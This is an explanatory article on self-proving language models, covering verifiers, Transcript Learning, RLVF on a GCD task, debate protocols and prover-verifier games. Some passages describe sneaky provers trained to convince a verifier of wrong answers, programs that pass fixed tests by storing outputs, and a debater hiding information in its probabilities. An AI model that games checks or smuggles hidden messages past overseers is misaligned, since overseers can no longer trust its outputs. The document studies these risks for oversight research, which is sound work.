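The basic definition counts every wrong answer as equally wrong. Amit and colleagues also give a version for tasks where a close answer is good enough, such as counting the primes up to a number below a billion. This version adds a loss function, which measures how far an answer is from the truth, and a tolerance. If the tolerance is ten primes, soundness means that V rejects, with high probability, any count that is off by more than ten. Completeness only requires that the honest prover can prove the exact count, so V may accept or reject a count that is off by three.

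The bound carries over, so the model's answer is within the tolerance with probability at least β − s. This version also allows questions with several right answers or none. If a question has no acceptable answer, a sound verifier rejects whatever the model gives, so a model's Verifiability can't be much higher than the share of questions that have an acceptable answer.

### A proof that 21 is the greatest common divisor

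Amit and colleagues tested the idea on the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two whole numbers, the largest number that divides both. The proof system uses Bézout's identity, the result that the GCD of two numbers is always a sum of whole-number multiples of them, where the multiples may be negative. The model gives its answer along with the two whole-number multipliers, called Bézout coefficients, as the proof.

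For 252 and 105, the answer is 21 and the coefficients are −2 and 5. The verifier makes two checks:

1. 21 divides both numbers, since 252 = 12 · 21 and 105 = 5 · 21.
2. The coefficients give the answer, since 5 · 105 − 2 · 252 = 525 − 504 = 21.

The first check shows that 21 is a common divisor, and the second shows that no common divisor is larger. Any number that divides both 252 and 105 also divides every sum of their multiples, including 21, so it can't be greater than 21.

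A wrong answer fails one of the checks whatever coefficients come with it. Suppose the model outputs 7 as the GCD of 252 and 105. This passes the first check, because 7 divides both numbers. But 252 and 105 are both multiples of 21, so every sum of their multiples is too, and no coefficients can produce the 7 that the second check requires.

If the model claims 42, its answer passes the second check, because 252 − 2 · 105 = 42, but fails the first, because 42 does not divide 105. The first check rejects anything that isn't a common divisor, and the second rejects any common divisor that is too small. The soundness error is therefore 0. The completeness error is also 0, because suitable coefficients always exist.

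In the experiment, the proof is a single message, and the verifier asks no questions and uses no randomness, so this is an ordinary written proof, the kind that defines NP. The definition of a self-proving model allows many rounds of questions, but the experiment does not test whether a model can learn to answer them.

The verifier could also compute the GCD itself almost as quickly as it can check an answer, because Euclid's algorithm, described below, needs at most 18 divisions for numbers up to 10,000. The task is still useful as a demonstration because correct answers and proofs take little computation to generate and the verifier is known to be correct.

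### Transcript Learning

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters by following the slope of a loss, but V is an arbitrary program that outputs only "accept" or "reject", so it provides no slope to follow. Amit and colleagues propose two ways to train a model to satisfy V without one.

The first, Transcript Learning, has the model imitate successful proofs. An honest prover convinces V on many inputs, and a program records each transcript, which consists of the answer, V's questions and the prover's replies. For the GCD, Euclid's algorithm produces these transcripts with very little computation. The model then learns to continue each input with its transcript, one token at a time, but it learns to predict only the prover's tokens because V supplies the questions when the model is in use. A token is a unit of text, here usually one digit of a number.

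For each prover token in a transcript, let α be the probability that the model gives to that token after reading everything before it, and let d be the direction in which the parameters should move to raise log α fastest. If the prover sends C tokens, the update is

θ ← θ + λ · (α₁ · α₂ · … · α_C) · (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_C)

where λ is the learning rate. The product of the α's is the probability that the model would reproduce the whole transcript, given the same questions. If a proof has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36.

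On average, this update points in the direction that most rapidly increases the agreement A(θ), the probability that the model's replies exactly match the honest prover's. This is because the slope of a probability equals the probability times the slope of its logarithm. The sum of the d's appears because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

Agreement is a lower bound on Verifiability, because V accepts every transcript from the honest prover, so raising A(θ) raises the minimum possible Verifiability. Verifiability can be much higher than agreement, since many claims have more than one proof. For 252 and 105, the coefficients −7 and 17 are as valid as the honest prover's −2 and 5, because 17 · 105 − 7 · 252 is also 21. If a model gives the honest prover's coefficients 40% of the time and the second pair 30% of the time, its Verifiability on that input is 70% but its agreement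 is 40%.

The honest prover should therefore give the same proof every time. If it chose between these two pairs by tossing a coin, a model that always gave one of them would have a Verifiability of 100%, but its agreement could never exceed 50%. The extended Euclidean algorithm avoids this problem because it is deterministic.

In theory, the product in the update makes early progress slow. An untrained model that gives equal probability to 210 possible tokens would reproduce a ten-token proof with a probability of about 6 in 10²⁴, so its first steps would be tiny. Standard language-model training on example texts leaves out the product, so the size of each step doesn't depend on the probability of the whole text.

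### How many transcripts are enough

Theorem 5.1 gives conditions under which Transcript Learning works. If they hold, the expected Verifiability of the trained model is at least 1 − ε once the number of transcripts N satisfies

N ≥ 4 · (C · B₁ · B₂ / ε)²

Paradise presents the result in this form. C is the maximum number of tokens the prover sends. B₁ limits how quickly the logarithms of the model's token probabilities can change as the parameters change. B₂ limits how far a good set of parameters may be from the starting point.

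The number of transcripts needed grows with the square of the proof's length. If 1 million transcripts are enough for ten-token proofs, 100-token proofs need 100 million, provided the other quantities stay the same. Cutting the permitted failure rate from 10% to 1% also multiplies the number by 100. Complexity theorists have long tried to keep proofs short to save communication, and Amit and colleagues present the theorem as another reason to do so.

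The theorem also requires that a good solution exist among the models, which in Paradise's version means that some parameters have an agreement of at least 1 − ε/2, where agreement is the probability of reproducing the honest transcripts. The paper's informal statement requires only that some parameters have a Verifiability of 1 − ε/2. That would not be enough, because training raises agreement, and a model that produces different but valid proofs could have perfect Verifiability and no agreement.

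The most demanding assumption is that A(θ) is concave, or dome-shaped, so that training can't get stuck on a lower peak. Neural networks with several layers generally don't have this property. A(θ) also can't be concave over all parameter values unless it is flat, which would leave training nothing to improve. This is because A(θ) is a probability, so it never falls below 0, and a concave function with a lower limit over an unbounded parameter space must be flat. The assumption can therefore only make sense within a limited region around the starting point, and training has to stay inside that region.

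Amit and colleagues describe concavity as a simplifying assumption, common in machine learning theory, that helps build intuition even where it fails in practice. The theorem is best read as an explanation of why imitating proofs can produce a model that proves its answers, not as a prediction of how many transcripts a transformer will need.

Zhao and Kang (2026), in *Self-proving LLM (contd.)*, their notes on Paradise's lecture, give efficiency as the reason to train a model when an honest prover already exists. An honest prover has to handle every possible input, including the hardest, whereas the model only has to handle typical ones and may need less computation to do so. The computation saved then has to exceed the computation used to generate the transcripts and train on them. This is impossible for the GCD, because Euclid's algorithm takes a few divisions and the model performs millions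 of multiplications for each token.

### Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback

The second method, Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback (RLVF), needs no honest prover. It repeats the following steps:

1. Take a random input and have the model answer it.
2. Run the verifier's code to ask each question, and have the model reply.
3. If V accepts at the end, adjust the parameters to make every token the model produced more likely. If V rejects, change nothing.

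The method doesn't need the correct answers either, because it uses V's acceptance as the training signal. Amit and colleagues took the idea from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs. Having a program check millions of proofs is much cheaper than collecting human ratings, but the program gives only one bit of feedback, accept or reject, at the end.

The update has no product of probabilities, because the model generates the transcripts itself. A proof that the model would produce once in 100 attempts appears in about 1% of its transcripts, and this frequency replaces the product. Amit and colleagues prove that the average update points in the direction that most rapidly increases Verifiability itself, rather than a lower bound on it. Any valid proof counts, so a model that finds −7 and 17 for 252 and 105 gets the same reinforcement as one that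 finds −2 and 5.

Optimising a model against a checker usually risks teaching the model to exploit the checker's mistakes. Proved soundness limits this risk. The GCD verifier never accepts a wrong answer, so training never reinforces one. A trained verifier, like the one in nip, does not offer this protection. The same update later became common in training language models, as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, but Paradise notes that the verifiers have "rarely been provably sound".

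RLVF learns only from proofs that V accepts, which is a weakness when the model rarely produces one. Suppose a model guesses both coefficients at random from the numbers it can write with two digits in the experiment's notation. For a pair of inputs close to 10,000 with a GCD of 1, it would find a valid proof about once in a billion attempts, and it would learn nothing from near misses because V rejects them too. RLVF therefore needs a model that already succeeds fairly often. Amit and colleagues get one by using Transcript Learning first, a combination that Zhao and Kang describe as the usual practice.

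Nobody has proved that RLVF converges to a model with high Verifiability. Each step points in a direction that increases Verifiability on average, but this doesn't guarantee that training reaches the maximum, and kinds of input on which the model never succeeds contribute nothing to the direction. In March 2026, Paradise still described a convergence proof as challenging and listed bounds on the number of samples as work in progress.

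### The experiment

The model was a GPT-style transformer with 6.3 million parameters, small enough to train on a single graphics processor. It followed earlier experiments by François Charton, who had trained transformers to compute GCDs without proofs. The inputs were pairs of numbers between 1 and 10,000, drawn from a log-uniform distribution, in which a number is about as likely to fall between 10 and 100 as between 1,000 and 10,000.

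The researchers wrote the numbers in base 210, so no input needs more than two digits. For example, 252 has the digits 1 and 42. The training set had 1,024,000 examples. Transcript Learning ran for 100,000 iterations of 1,024 examples each, or about 100 passes through the data.

They then tested each model on 1,000 pairs that were not in the training set:

| Training | Correct answers (%) | Verifiability (%) |
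|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8 | – |
| Transcript Learning | 98.8 | 60.3 |
| Transcript Learning, then RLVF | 98.9 | 78.3 |
| Transcript Learning with annotations | 98.6 | 96.0 |

Learning to prove answers lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. With 1,000 test pairs, the differences in accuracy between the three self-proving models could be due to chance. Their differences in Verifiability are far larger than chance would explain, since the standard error is at most about 1.5 points.

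Because the soundness error is 0, every accepted answer is correct. Subtracting Verifiability from accuracy therefore gives the share of answers that were correct but unproved. This share was 38.5% after plain Transcript Learning, 20.6% after RLVF and 2.6% with annotations.

A rejection is much stronger evidence of a wrong answer when the model is trained with annotations. After plain Transcript Learning, V rejects 39.7% of answers, but only 1.2% of all answers are wrong, so about 97% of the rejected answers are correct. With annotations, V rejects 4.0% of answers, and 1.4% of all answers are wrong, so about a third of the rejected answers are wrong.

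Correct answers were much easier to learn than proofs, partly because of how the GCDs are distributed and how the numbers are written. A model that always answered 1 would be right for about two-thirds of the pairs in this distribution. Base 210 helps with many of the rest. Since 210 = 2 · 3 · 5 · 7, the last digit shows whether a number is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7, just as the last decimal digit shows whether it is divisible by 2 or 5. For example, the last digit of 252 is 42, which is divisible by 2, 3 and 7, and the last digit of 105 is 105, which is divisible by 3, 5 and 7. The shared factors are 3 and 7, and their product, 21, is the GCD.

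There is no such shortcut for the coefficients. For 100 and 37, the GCD is 1, and a valid proof is 10 · 100 − 27 · 37 = 1. If the model writes 26 in place of 27, the result is 38 instead of 1, so the verifier rejects the proof.

Leaving the test pairs out of the training set is also a weaker safeguard than it looks, because the training set could still contain the proof for a test pair, attached to a smaller pair. For example, dividing 252 and 105 by 21 gives 12 and 5, which have the same coefficients (5 · 5 − 2 · 12 = 1). This can affect only pairs whose GCD is above 1, about a third of the total.

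### Where the reinforcement run started

The published account gives three different starting Verifiability values for the RLVF run. The results table implies a rise from 60.3% to 78.3%, the text describes a rise from 40% to 79.3%, and a plot of the run starts at 48%.

The gap between starting points is too large to be chance, because two measurements of the same model on 1,000 pairs would rarely differ by more than about four points. The text calls the improvement "nearly-twofold", which fits only a start at 40%. The run may have begun with a model from an earlier stage of Transcript Learning, before it had reached 60.3%. If so, the table is misleading, because it seems to show RLVF improving the model in the row above.

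The final figures of 78.3% and 79.3% do agree within the margin of error. So RLVF brought a partly trained model to a Verifiability of nearly 80% without any further honest transcripts, but it could have contributed anywhere from 18 to 39 percentage points.

The improvement was also slow, taking four million iterations, 40 times as many as Transcript Learning. The table has no result for RLVF applied to a model trained with annotations. Such a model would be a better starting point because nearly all of its attempts already succeed, and the result would show whether RLVF can close the remaining gap.

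The first version of the paper, from 2024, had no RLVF result. It reported a Verifiability of 96.7% for the annotated model, and Paradise's 2026 lecture still uses that figure. The difference from 96.0% is within the margin of error. The published version appeared at NeurIPS under a new title, *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2025). It presents RLVF and Transcript Learning as its two general methods.

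### Annotated steps

The largest improvement came from letting the model write out intermediate steps before the proof. Euclid's algorithm finds the GCD by repeated division. It divides the larger number by the smaller, then divides the smaller by the remainder, and so on until nothing is left over. The last remainder above zero is the GCD. The extended version also keeps track of how to write each remainder in terms of the original numbers. For 252 and 105, it goes as follows:

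- 252 divided by 105 leaves 42, so 42 = 252 − 2 · 105.
- 105 divided by 42 leaves 21, so 21 = 105 − 2 · 42 = 5 · 105 − 2 · 252.
- 42 divided by 21 leaves nothing, so the GCD is 21.

An annotated transcript includes the results of the first T steps before the final coefficients. The model learns to write these steps too, but a program removes them before the proof goes to V, so they can't affect soundness. V accepts valid coefficients and rejects wrong ones, regardless of whether the steps contain mistakes or look convincing.

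Annotations raised Verifiability from 60.3% to 96.0% in the same 100,000 iterations. This is consistent with Theorem 5.1, even though the number of examples in the theorem grows with transcript length, because that number is sufficient but may not be necessary, and because the theorem treats all tokens alike. A short proof can be hard to learn if the model has to do a long calculation before writing its first digit. Annotations make the text longer but each step easier. Keeping proofs short for the verifier and making them easy for a model to learn are therefore different design goals, and a system can meet both by trimming the annotations before it sends the proof.

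Amit and colleagues relate their two methods to the distinction between process and outcome supervision in training language models on mathematics. Process supervision gives feedback on each step, as Transcript Learning does, while outcome supervision gives feedback only on the result, as RLVF does. Transcript Learning did better than RLVF in this experiment, which matches an earlier finding that process supervision works better on a set of mathematics problems. But the models trained with Transcript Learning had perfect worked examples to copy, which might not be available for a harder task.

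### Does the model only copy the algorithm?

A model trained on T steps of Euclid's algorithm might learn only to carry out those steps, and would then fail on any pair that needs more than T. To test this, Amit and colleagues estimated from 100,000 random pairs that the algorithm finishes within three steps for 47% of pairs, four for 63% and five for 75%. These percentages are upper limits on the Verifiability of a model that can only carry out the steps it was trained on.

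The experiment used three random seeds for each value of T, the number of written steps. Verifiability rose with T, and every model exceeded its limit, so the models must do some of the calculation internally after the written steps run out.

The model without annotations is evidence of the same ability, since it wrote no steps and still proved 60.3% of its answers. Only 47% of pairs finish within three steps, so at least 13% of the test pairs, allowing for a small sampling error, must be ones that it proved and that needed four or more steps. The test doesn't show what the models do internally. They may compress several divisions into one pass through the network, or they may have learned patterns that work for common pairs and have little to do with Euclid's algorithm. Testing them separately on pairs that need six, eight or ten steps would help distinguish these two explanations.

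### The choice of number base

Charton had found that transformers compute GCDs more accurately when the base has many different prime factors, so the main experiment used base 210. Amit and colleagues checked whether the base also affects proofs. They chose 68 bases between 2 and 1,386, 17 each with one, two, three and four different prime factors, and trained one model per base on the same examples.

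Verifiability rose with the number of prime factors, but only by a few percentage points. Amit and colleagues suggest that the effect was small because these models trained on a tenth as many samples as those in the other experiments. The settings they report (20 passes through the data instead of about 100) put the fraction closer to a fifth. The shortcut through last digits may be another reason, since it helps with the answer but not with the coefficients.

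They call the result statistically significant because the error bars do not overlap. But the bars show one standard error, and bars of that size can fail to overlap by chance about one time in six even when the true averages are equal.

The comparison also mixes the number of different prime factors in a base with the base's size. The smallest number with four different prime factors is 210, so the inputs have at most two digits in every base of that group. Bases with a single prime factor can be as small as 2, where a number near 10,000 has 14 digits. Some models trained on bases with fewer prime factors may therefore have had longer proofs to learn, which could explain part of the difference. Comparing bases of similar size, such as 210 and 211, would separate the two effects, because every input has at most two digits in both bases but 211 is prime.

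## Which tasks have a usable proof system

The greatest-common-divisor experiment had two advantages that most tasks lack. A short program could check any answer and never accept a wrong one, and Euclid's algorithm supplied a million correct proofs with very little computation. A sound verifier is of little use to a self-proving model unless the model can learn to produce proofs that the verifier accepts, either from example proofs or through reinforcement learning, which needs enough early successes.

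### Proofs with an affordable honest prover

The theorem IP = PSPACE provides sound verifiers for a wide range of problems, but its honest prover is far too slow to supply examples. *Towards a Doubly Efficient IP = PSPACE* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the prover's running time as exponential in S log S, where S is the amount of memory the computation uses. For a computation with 100 bits of memory, that is roughly 2⁶⁶⁰ steps, while the computation itself can take at most about 2¹⁰⁰ steps before it repeats a state.

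In a doubly-efficient proof, the honest prover's time is polynomial in the time the computation takes, and the verifier needs far less time than the computation. Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum introduced the idea in 2008, with a protocol for computations written as circuits. A circuit consists of layers of simple gates, each of which combines two values from the layer before. The verifier's time grows with the number of layers and the length of the input, but hardly at all with the number of gates.

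The protocol relies on an older method called sum-check, which uses the fact that two different straight lines meet at most once. Suppose the verifier needs the sum of g(x, y) = 2x + y + 3xy over the four cases where x and y are each 0 or 1. The true sum is 0 + 1 + 2 + 6 = 9.

1. The prover claims 9 and sends the line 7x + 1, which should equal g(x, 0) + g(x, 1). The verifier checks that the line's values at 0 and 1 add up to 9, and they do (1 + 8).
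2. The verifier picks a random x, say 5, where the line's value is 36. The prover sends the line 16y + 10, which should equal g(5, y). Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 36 (10 + 26).
3. The verifier picks a random y, say 4, where the second line's value is 74. It computes g(5, 4) itself, gets 74 and accepts.

A prover that claims the sum is 10 has to send a false first line, such as 8x + 1. This line meets the true one only at x = 0, so if the verifier picks any other x, the prover has a new false claim to defend. Unless the verifier happens to pick a point where the false and true lines meet in a later round, its own calculation at the end exposes the prover. Real protocols do the arithmetic modulo a large prime such as 2⁶¹ − 1, which makes the chance of picking such a point less than one in a quintillion per round. With 30 variables instead of two, the sum would have about a billion terms,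 but the protocol would need only 30 rounds.

The 2008 protocol writes the values in each layer of the circuit as a polynomial. It then uses sum-check to turn a claim about the output into a claim about the layer before it, and repeats this until the claim is about the input, which the verifier already has.

This approach suits computations that can run largely in parallel, such as multiplying matrices or sorting. In a long chain of steps that each depend on the last, there are nearly as many layers as gates, so the verifier saves almost no work. Later protocols can handle long chains that use little memory. In Chen, Hong and colleagues' protocol, the prover sends snapshots of the memory at intervals. Each stretch between two snapshots becomes a smaller claim, and the protocol checks these claims together with less work than checking them one by one. The verifier's time is polynomial in the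 memory and in 2^√(log T), where T is the number of steps. For a trillion steps, 2^√(log T) is only about 80.

All these protocols need exact arithmetic, but neural networks and most scientific programs round their results. The usual solution is to prove a rounded version of the calculation, but that does not show how close the rounded result is to the exact one. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta et al., 2026) describes a protocol in which both parties can round. The verifier always accepts an honest prover whose result is within a small tolerance of the exact value, and with high probability it rejects any result outside a larger tolerance.

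If the hidden constant in the precision formula is 1, the formula gives roughly 55,000 bits per number for a circuit with 100 layers and a billion gates at a soundness error of 1%. Neural networks typically use 32 bits or fewer. The formula gives a sufficient precision, not necessarily the minimum, so a better analysis might lower it.

### Where the example proofs come from

If the honest prover is efficient, anyone with its code can run it on sample questions and record the transcripts. Amit and colleagues give this as one way to get training data. But users could also run the same code directly, and it would make no mistakes.

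*iSMC* (Czerner, Esparza and Winslow, 2026) presents a model checker that interactively proves its answers. A model checker is an ordinary program that decides whether a system, such as a chip design, can ever break a given rule. With the prover limited to 15 minutes, the verifier never needed more than 3.6 seconds, and the chance of accepting a wrong result was at most 2.54 in ten million. Proving an answer took at most about 2.8 times as long as finding it. The tool was on average 5.84 times slower than NuSMV, an established model checker that does not prove its answers.

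A trained prover is more useful when answers are hard to find, but then there is no efficient honest prover to learn from. Amit and colleagues suggest generating the training data backwards, by making the proof first and then the problem it solves. Their example comes from cryptography, where some systems need a large prime p together with the prime factors of p − 1. Factoring p − 1 is generally hard, but it is easy to multiply primes together, add 1 and test whether the result is prime. For example, 2 · 3 · 3 · 5 = 90 fails because 91 is not prime, but 2 · 3 · 3 · 7 = 126 works because 127 is prime. The model then trains on 127 as the question and the prime factors of 126 as the proof. Finding a 600-digit prime this way may take hundreds of attempts, but each needs only a quick test.

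The method works only if the generated problems resemble those the model will be used on. If the generator multiplies many small primes, p − 1 will be easy to factor by trial division, and the model may learn only that technique. In a random 600-digit number, the largest prime factor has about 370 digits on average. The generator can avoid this bias here by using a simple method Adam Kalai found in 2003, which draws numbers uniformly at random together with their factors.

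Even unbiased data would not make factoring easy. A model that learned to produce these proofs for typical large primes would be a new factoring algorithm, and a fast one may not exist. Backward generation is more promising for problems that are hard in the worst case but have patterns a model can learn. Bias is harder to avoid in these problems, because a generator that starts from random proofs will mostly produce theorems that nobody would ask about.

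### Machine-checked mathematics and code

Proof assistants such as Lean and Coq are one-message proof systems that cover most of mathematics. Someone states a theorem in a formal language, a model writes a proof in the same language, and a small program checks that each step follows from the rules. If that program has no bugs, the soundness error is 0. Amit and colleagues point out that models trained to write such proofs already fit their definition of a self-proving model. So does AlphaGeometry, which proves olympiad geometry problems. Models that write proofs in ordinary English do not fit the definition, because no sound algorithm checks their work.

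These examples date from 2024 or earlier, and models have become far better at mathematics since then. Better models can prove more of the true statements, and the checker remains sound against them without any changes. But no model will be able to prove every true statement, since some have no proof in a given system and others have only proofs too long to write down. Interactive protocols are also still difficult for current models, as the test by Shu and colleagues showed.

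A proof assistant can also check that a program meets a specification, but not that the specification matches what its author intended. For example, if the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list provably meets it. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Similarly, if a theorem's statement mistakenly assumes that some number is both above 10 and below 5, any conclusion follows.

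Even experts' formal statements can differ from what they publish. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) formalised one of their own theorems in Lean. The formal protocol differs from the printed one in its constants and in how it gets its random numbers, so the Lean proof does not cover the protocol exactly as printed. They tell readers who are unsure to trust the formal constants.

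The problem is worse if the model itself translates a user's question into formal language, because the translation is another untrusted output that the checker's soundness does not cover. Training that rewards accepted proofs would also favour translations that are easy to prove.

### Verifiable rewards

Amit and colleagues describe reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as an implementation of their RLVF. The version Nathan Lambert and colleagues published in 2024 uses the same training loop, except for an added penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

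The similarity holds only during training. For mathematics questions, the program often compares the model's final answer with an answer key. This works well in training because a correct key never accepts a wrong answer to a question it contains. But a user with a new question has no key. The model's written reasoning can't replace the key, because this kind of training rewards only the final answer, whether or not the reasoning is valid.

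A test suite for code can still be available when someone uses the model, but passing it does not prove the code correct. A program that is wrong on 1% of inputs will pass 20 random tests about 82% of the time. Fixed tests are even weaker against a dishonest prover, because a program can store the expected outputs and be wrong on every other input, which makes the soundness error 1.

Some rewards come from a sound verifier. For example, Lean can check a proof, and a word count can check whether an output follows an instruction to use at most 100 words. Users can run the same checks on every new output, so the guarantee still holds after training.

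### Debate about human judgements

No program can check whether a contract clause is fair or a medical study is well designed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed doubly-efficient debates for computations that consult a black box such as human judgement. The honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, whereas in earlier theorems about debate it could need exponential time.

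The simplest version assumes that every question has one fixed answer. Debater A writes out the whole computation, including the human answers it predicts. Debater B names one step that it considers wrong, and the verifier checks only that step. If A's conclusion is false, at least one step must be wrong, and an honest B can find it by doing the computation itself. If every step is right, there is no error for B to find. For a contract with 10,000 passages, a person might have to judge only one.

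People disagree, so a second version gives each question a probability that the answer will be "yes". The paper's example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Suppose A leaves out a study and predicts that 75% of raters would find a clear flaw in that study. If B objects, the verifier asks actual raters, and A wins if the result is close enough to 75%.

How closely the poll must match depends on a number K, which measures how strongly small changes in the judges' probabilities can affect the final result. With K = 1, the published protocol requires a match within about 0.17 percentage points, and the verifier collects about 20 million judgements. This number is a constant in the theorem because it does not grow with the length of the computation. A tighter analysis would probably lower it, but a poll of a few hundred people could not detect a difference of 0.17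 percentage points.

The number of judgements also grows with the square of K. K is small if the result depends on a clear majority of many judgements, but large if a single judgement can decide it. Suppose a contract passes only if reviewers approve all of its 1,000 passages. It always passes if each approval is certain, but only 37% of the time if each has a probability of 0.999. Lowering each probability by 0.001 lowers the chance of passing by 0.63, so K is at least 630. The theorem saves judgements only if K grows more slowly than the square root of the number of steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues motivate their work with contracts in which every passage has to be right, but only the version with fixed answers is efficient for such contracts.

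Both versions also assume that the debaters can predict human answers very accurately, and that a person could in principle have checked the whole argument. Without the second assumption, a dishonest debater can quickly write an argument whose flaw would take an honest one exponential time to find. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by the same three researchers, addresses this by having B estimate the probability that each smaller claim is true instead of finding the flaw. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) proves that an honest debater can win if it finds a way to break the problem into parts so that errors in a few of them have little effect on the whole, which is again difficult for a contract that fails because of one bad passage.

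Tolerating small errors also lets a debater pass on information about an unrelated matter. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debater can do this by slightly shifting its stated probabilities, and still win. The amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

### One prover instead of two

Debate fails if neither debater is truthful. In *How to Avoid Debate*, from July 2026, Chen and colleagues replace the two debaters with a single prover. Their judge always gives the same yes-or-no answer to the same question. A 2025 theorem by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan rules out efficient single-prover protocols for all computations that consult such a judge, so Chen and colleagues need an extra assumption. The main one is robustness to changes in up to a fraction ε of the judge's answers, as in the rewinding protocol of Guan and colleagues.

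The cheapest protocol for robust computations has three steps:

1. The prover runs the computation, records every question to the judge with its answer, and sends a short hash that fixes the record.
2. The prover shows that the computation gives the claimed result if the recorded answers are right. This claim no longer involves the judge, so an existing cryptographic proof system can handle it.
3. The verifier opens 2/ε random entries in the record and puts those questions to the real judge.

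As with rewinding, the protocol detects false results by random sampling, and here each run misses a false result at most about 14% of the time. If ε is 1%, each run needs 200 judgements, whether the full computation uses a hundred thousand or ten million.

This version is sound only against provers with limited computing power. Other versions are sound against any prover, but their verifier must also check that the recorded questions are the ones the computation would generate. If no question depends on an earlier answer, the verifier can check this with the 2008 protocol. Otherwise, it runs a further check for each level of dependence. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

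| Assumption | Sound against | Questions to the judge | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, no question depends on an earlier answer | Any prover | 1/ε | Grow with the circuit's depth |
| Robust, d levels of dependent questions | Any prover | d/ε | Grow with d times the depth |
| Robust, any questions | Provers with limited computing power | 1/ε | Constant |
| Judge is a low-degree polynomial | Provers with limited computing power | 1 | Grow very slowly |

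The last row does not fit human judges, because its verifier asks for the value of the polynomial at a random point, which is almost never a meaningful question. Databases fit better, since any database table can be extended to such a polynomial. But someone the verifier trusts has to calculate the value at that point, which generally means going through the whole table.

Robustness is a strong requirement as well. Chen and colleagues also begin with the example of a long contract, where changing one answer can reverse the verdict. They suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, for example by asking several people and taking the majority. That makes each judgement more reliable but does not raise ε. If 101 reviewers judge each of 1,000 passages, changing 51 of the 101,000 answers can still reverse the verdict on one passage, and therefore the verdict on the contract. So ε is only about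 0.05%, and the verifier needs about 4,000 judgements, four times as many as asking one person about every passage.

The verifier also rejects an honest prover if even one sampled answer differs from the judge's. A model that predicts human answers with 99% accuracy would pass a check of 200 questions only about 13% of the time. The prover could collect human answers to every question in advance, but that would use up the human effort the protocol is meant to save. A verifier that allowed a small share of mismatches would avoid the problem but would need a larger sample.

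*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) presents a protocol that needs neither robustness nor a truthful opponent. The judge digitally signs every answer, and the prover then shows that it has signed answers to all the questions and that they lead to the claimed result. This works for the contract, since the proof can cover all 1,000 approvals. The proof can also keep the contract secret, which Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız prove is impossible in general without signatures. But the reviewers still have to judge every passage once, so the method saves work only for those who check the result afterwards. The verifier also has to trust the signers to give honest answers and protect their keys.

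Chen and colleagues leave experiments to future work, including tests of which realistic tasks are robust. Their verifier needs a description of the computation it is checking. For the contract, that description is a list of questions whose answers would settle whether the contract is sound. They leave open what to do about tasks for which nobody can write such a list.

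## Language models and people as verifiers

For many tasks, nobody can write a checking program or a list of questions that would settle the answer. The verifier, a person or a language model, then has to read an argument in ordinary language and judge whether it is correct. Nobody can prove that such a verifier is sound, so researchers can only measure how often it accepts false claims.

### Training against a small verifier

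In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner and colleagues first trained a GPT-4-family model on grade-school mathematics with a reward for correct answers only. The model became accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unreadable. As training continued, people who had 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

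They then trained the model against a much smaller verifier. The model earned rewards for solutions that the verifier rated highly, provided they were correct when it played a helpful role and wrong when it played a sneaky one. After each round, they trained a new verifier on solutions from both roles. The main test used 75 people, who judged helpful solutions from later rounds faster and more accurately. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as those of the starting model, which solved fewer problems. Training against a small verifier therefore also helped people check solutions, at least in grade-school mathematics.

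This training lowered the model's accuracy, a loss known as the legibility tax. The model solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the version trained only to be correct, according to *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* by Kim and Lee.

The verifier's size also mattered. Training worked when the verifier's pretraining had used a thousandth as much compute as the prover's, but became unstable at a ten-thousandth. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes.

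### A solver and a translator

Kim and Lee try to avoid the tax by dividing the work, as Kirchner and colleagues suggested. They train a solver only to give correct answers and then freeze it. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's solution for the verifier.

The translator also has two roles. The faithful translator has to keep the solver's answer, right or wrong, and support it as convincingly as possible. The sneaky translator receives the correct answer and has to argue for a different one. The verifier estimates the probability that a solution's answer is correct, and its loss depends on the true answer rather than the solver's. In the ideal game, an output that fits the translator's role always gets a higher reward than one that doesn't, and among outputs that fit, more convincing ones get higher rewards.

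This changes the meaning of completeness. Kirchner and colleagues required the prover to be right on every problem, whereas Kim and Lee require only that the verifier accept the faithful translation whenever the solver's answer is right, so the solver may make mistakes. They prove that, when the verifier commits first, the equilibria correspond exactly to a faithful translator paired with a complete and sound verifier.

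In the theorem, a translation is faithful if it ends with the solver's answer, even if it gets there by a different route, so a faithful translation is not evidence of how the solver reasoned. The proof also assumes that some verifier could classify every solution correctly. Since a solution counts as correct if its final answer is correct, such a verifier could read only the last line. The theorem does not require the earlier steps to be clear, or even valid.

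Another problem is that when the solver is wrong, the ideal reward rewards the faithful translator for convincing the verifier of a wrong answer. Kim and Lee changed the reward in training to address this. The translator writes four versions of each solution, and a program rescales the verifier's scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A version that breaks its role or scores no higher than average gets a reward of −2. A faithful version with an above-average score gets that score as its reward if the solver was right, and the negative of that score if the solver was wrong.

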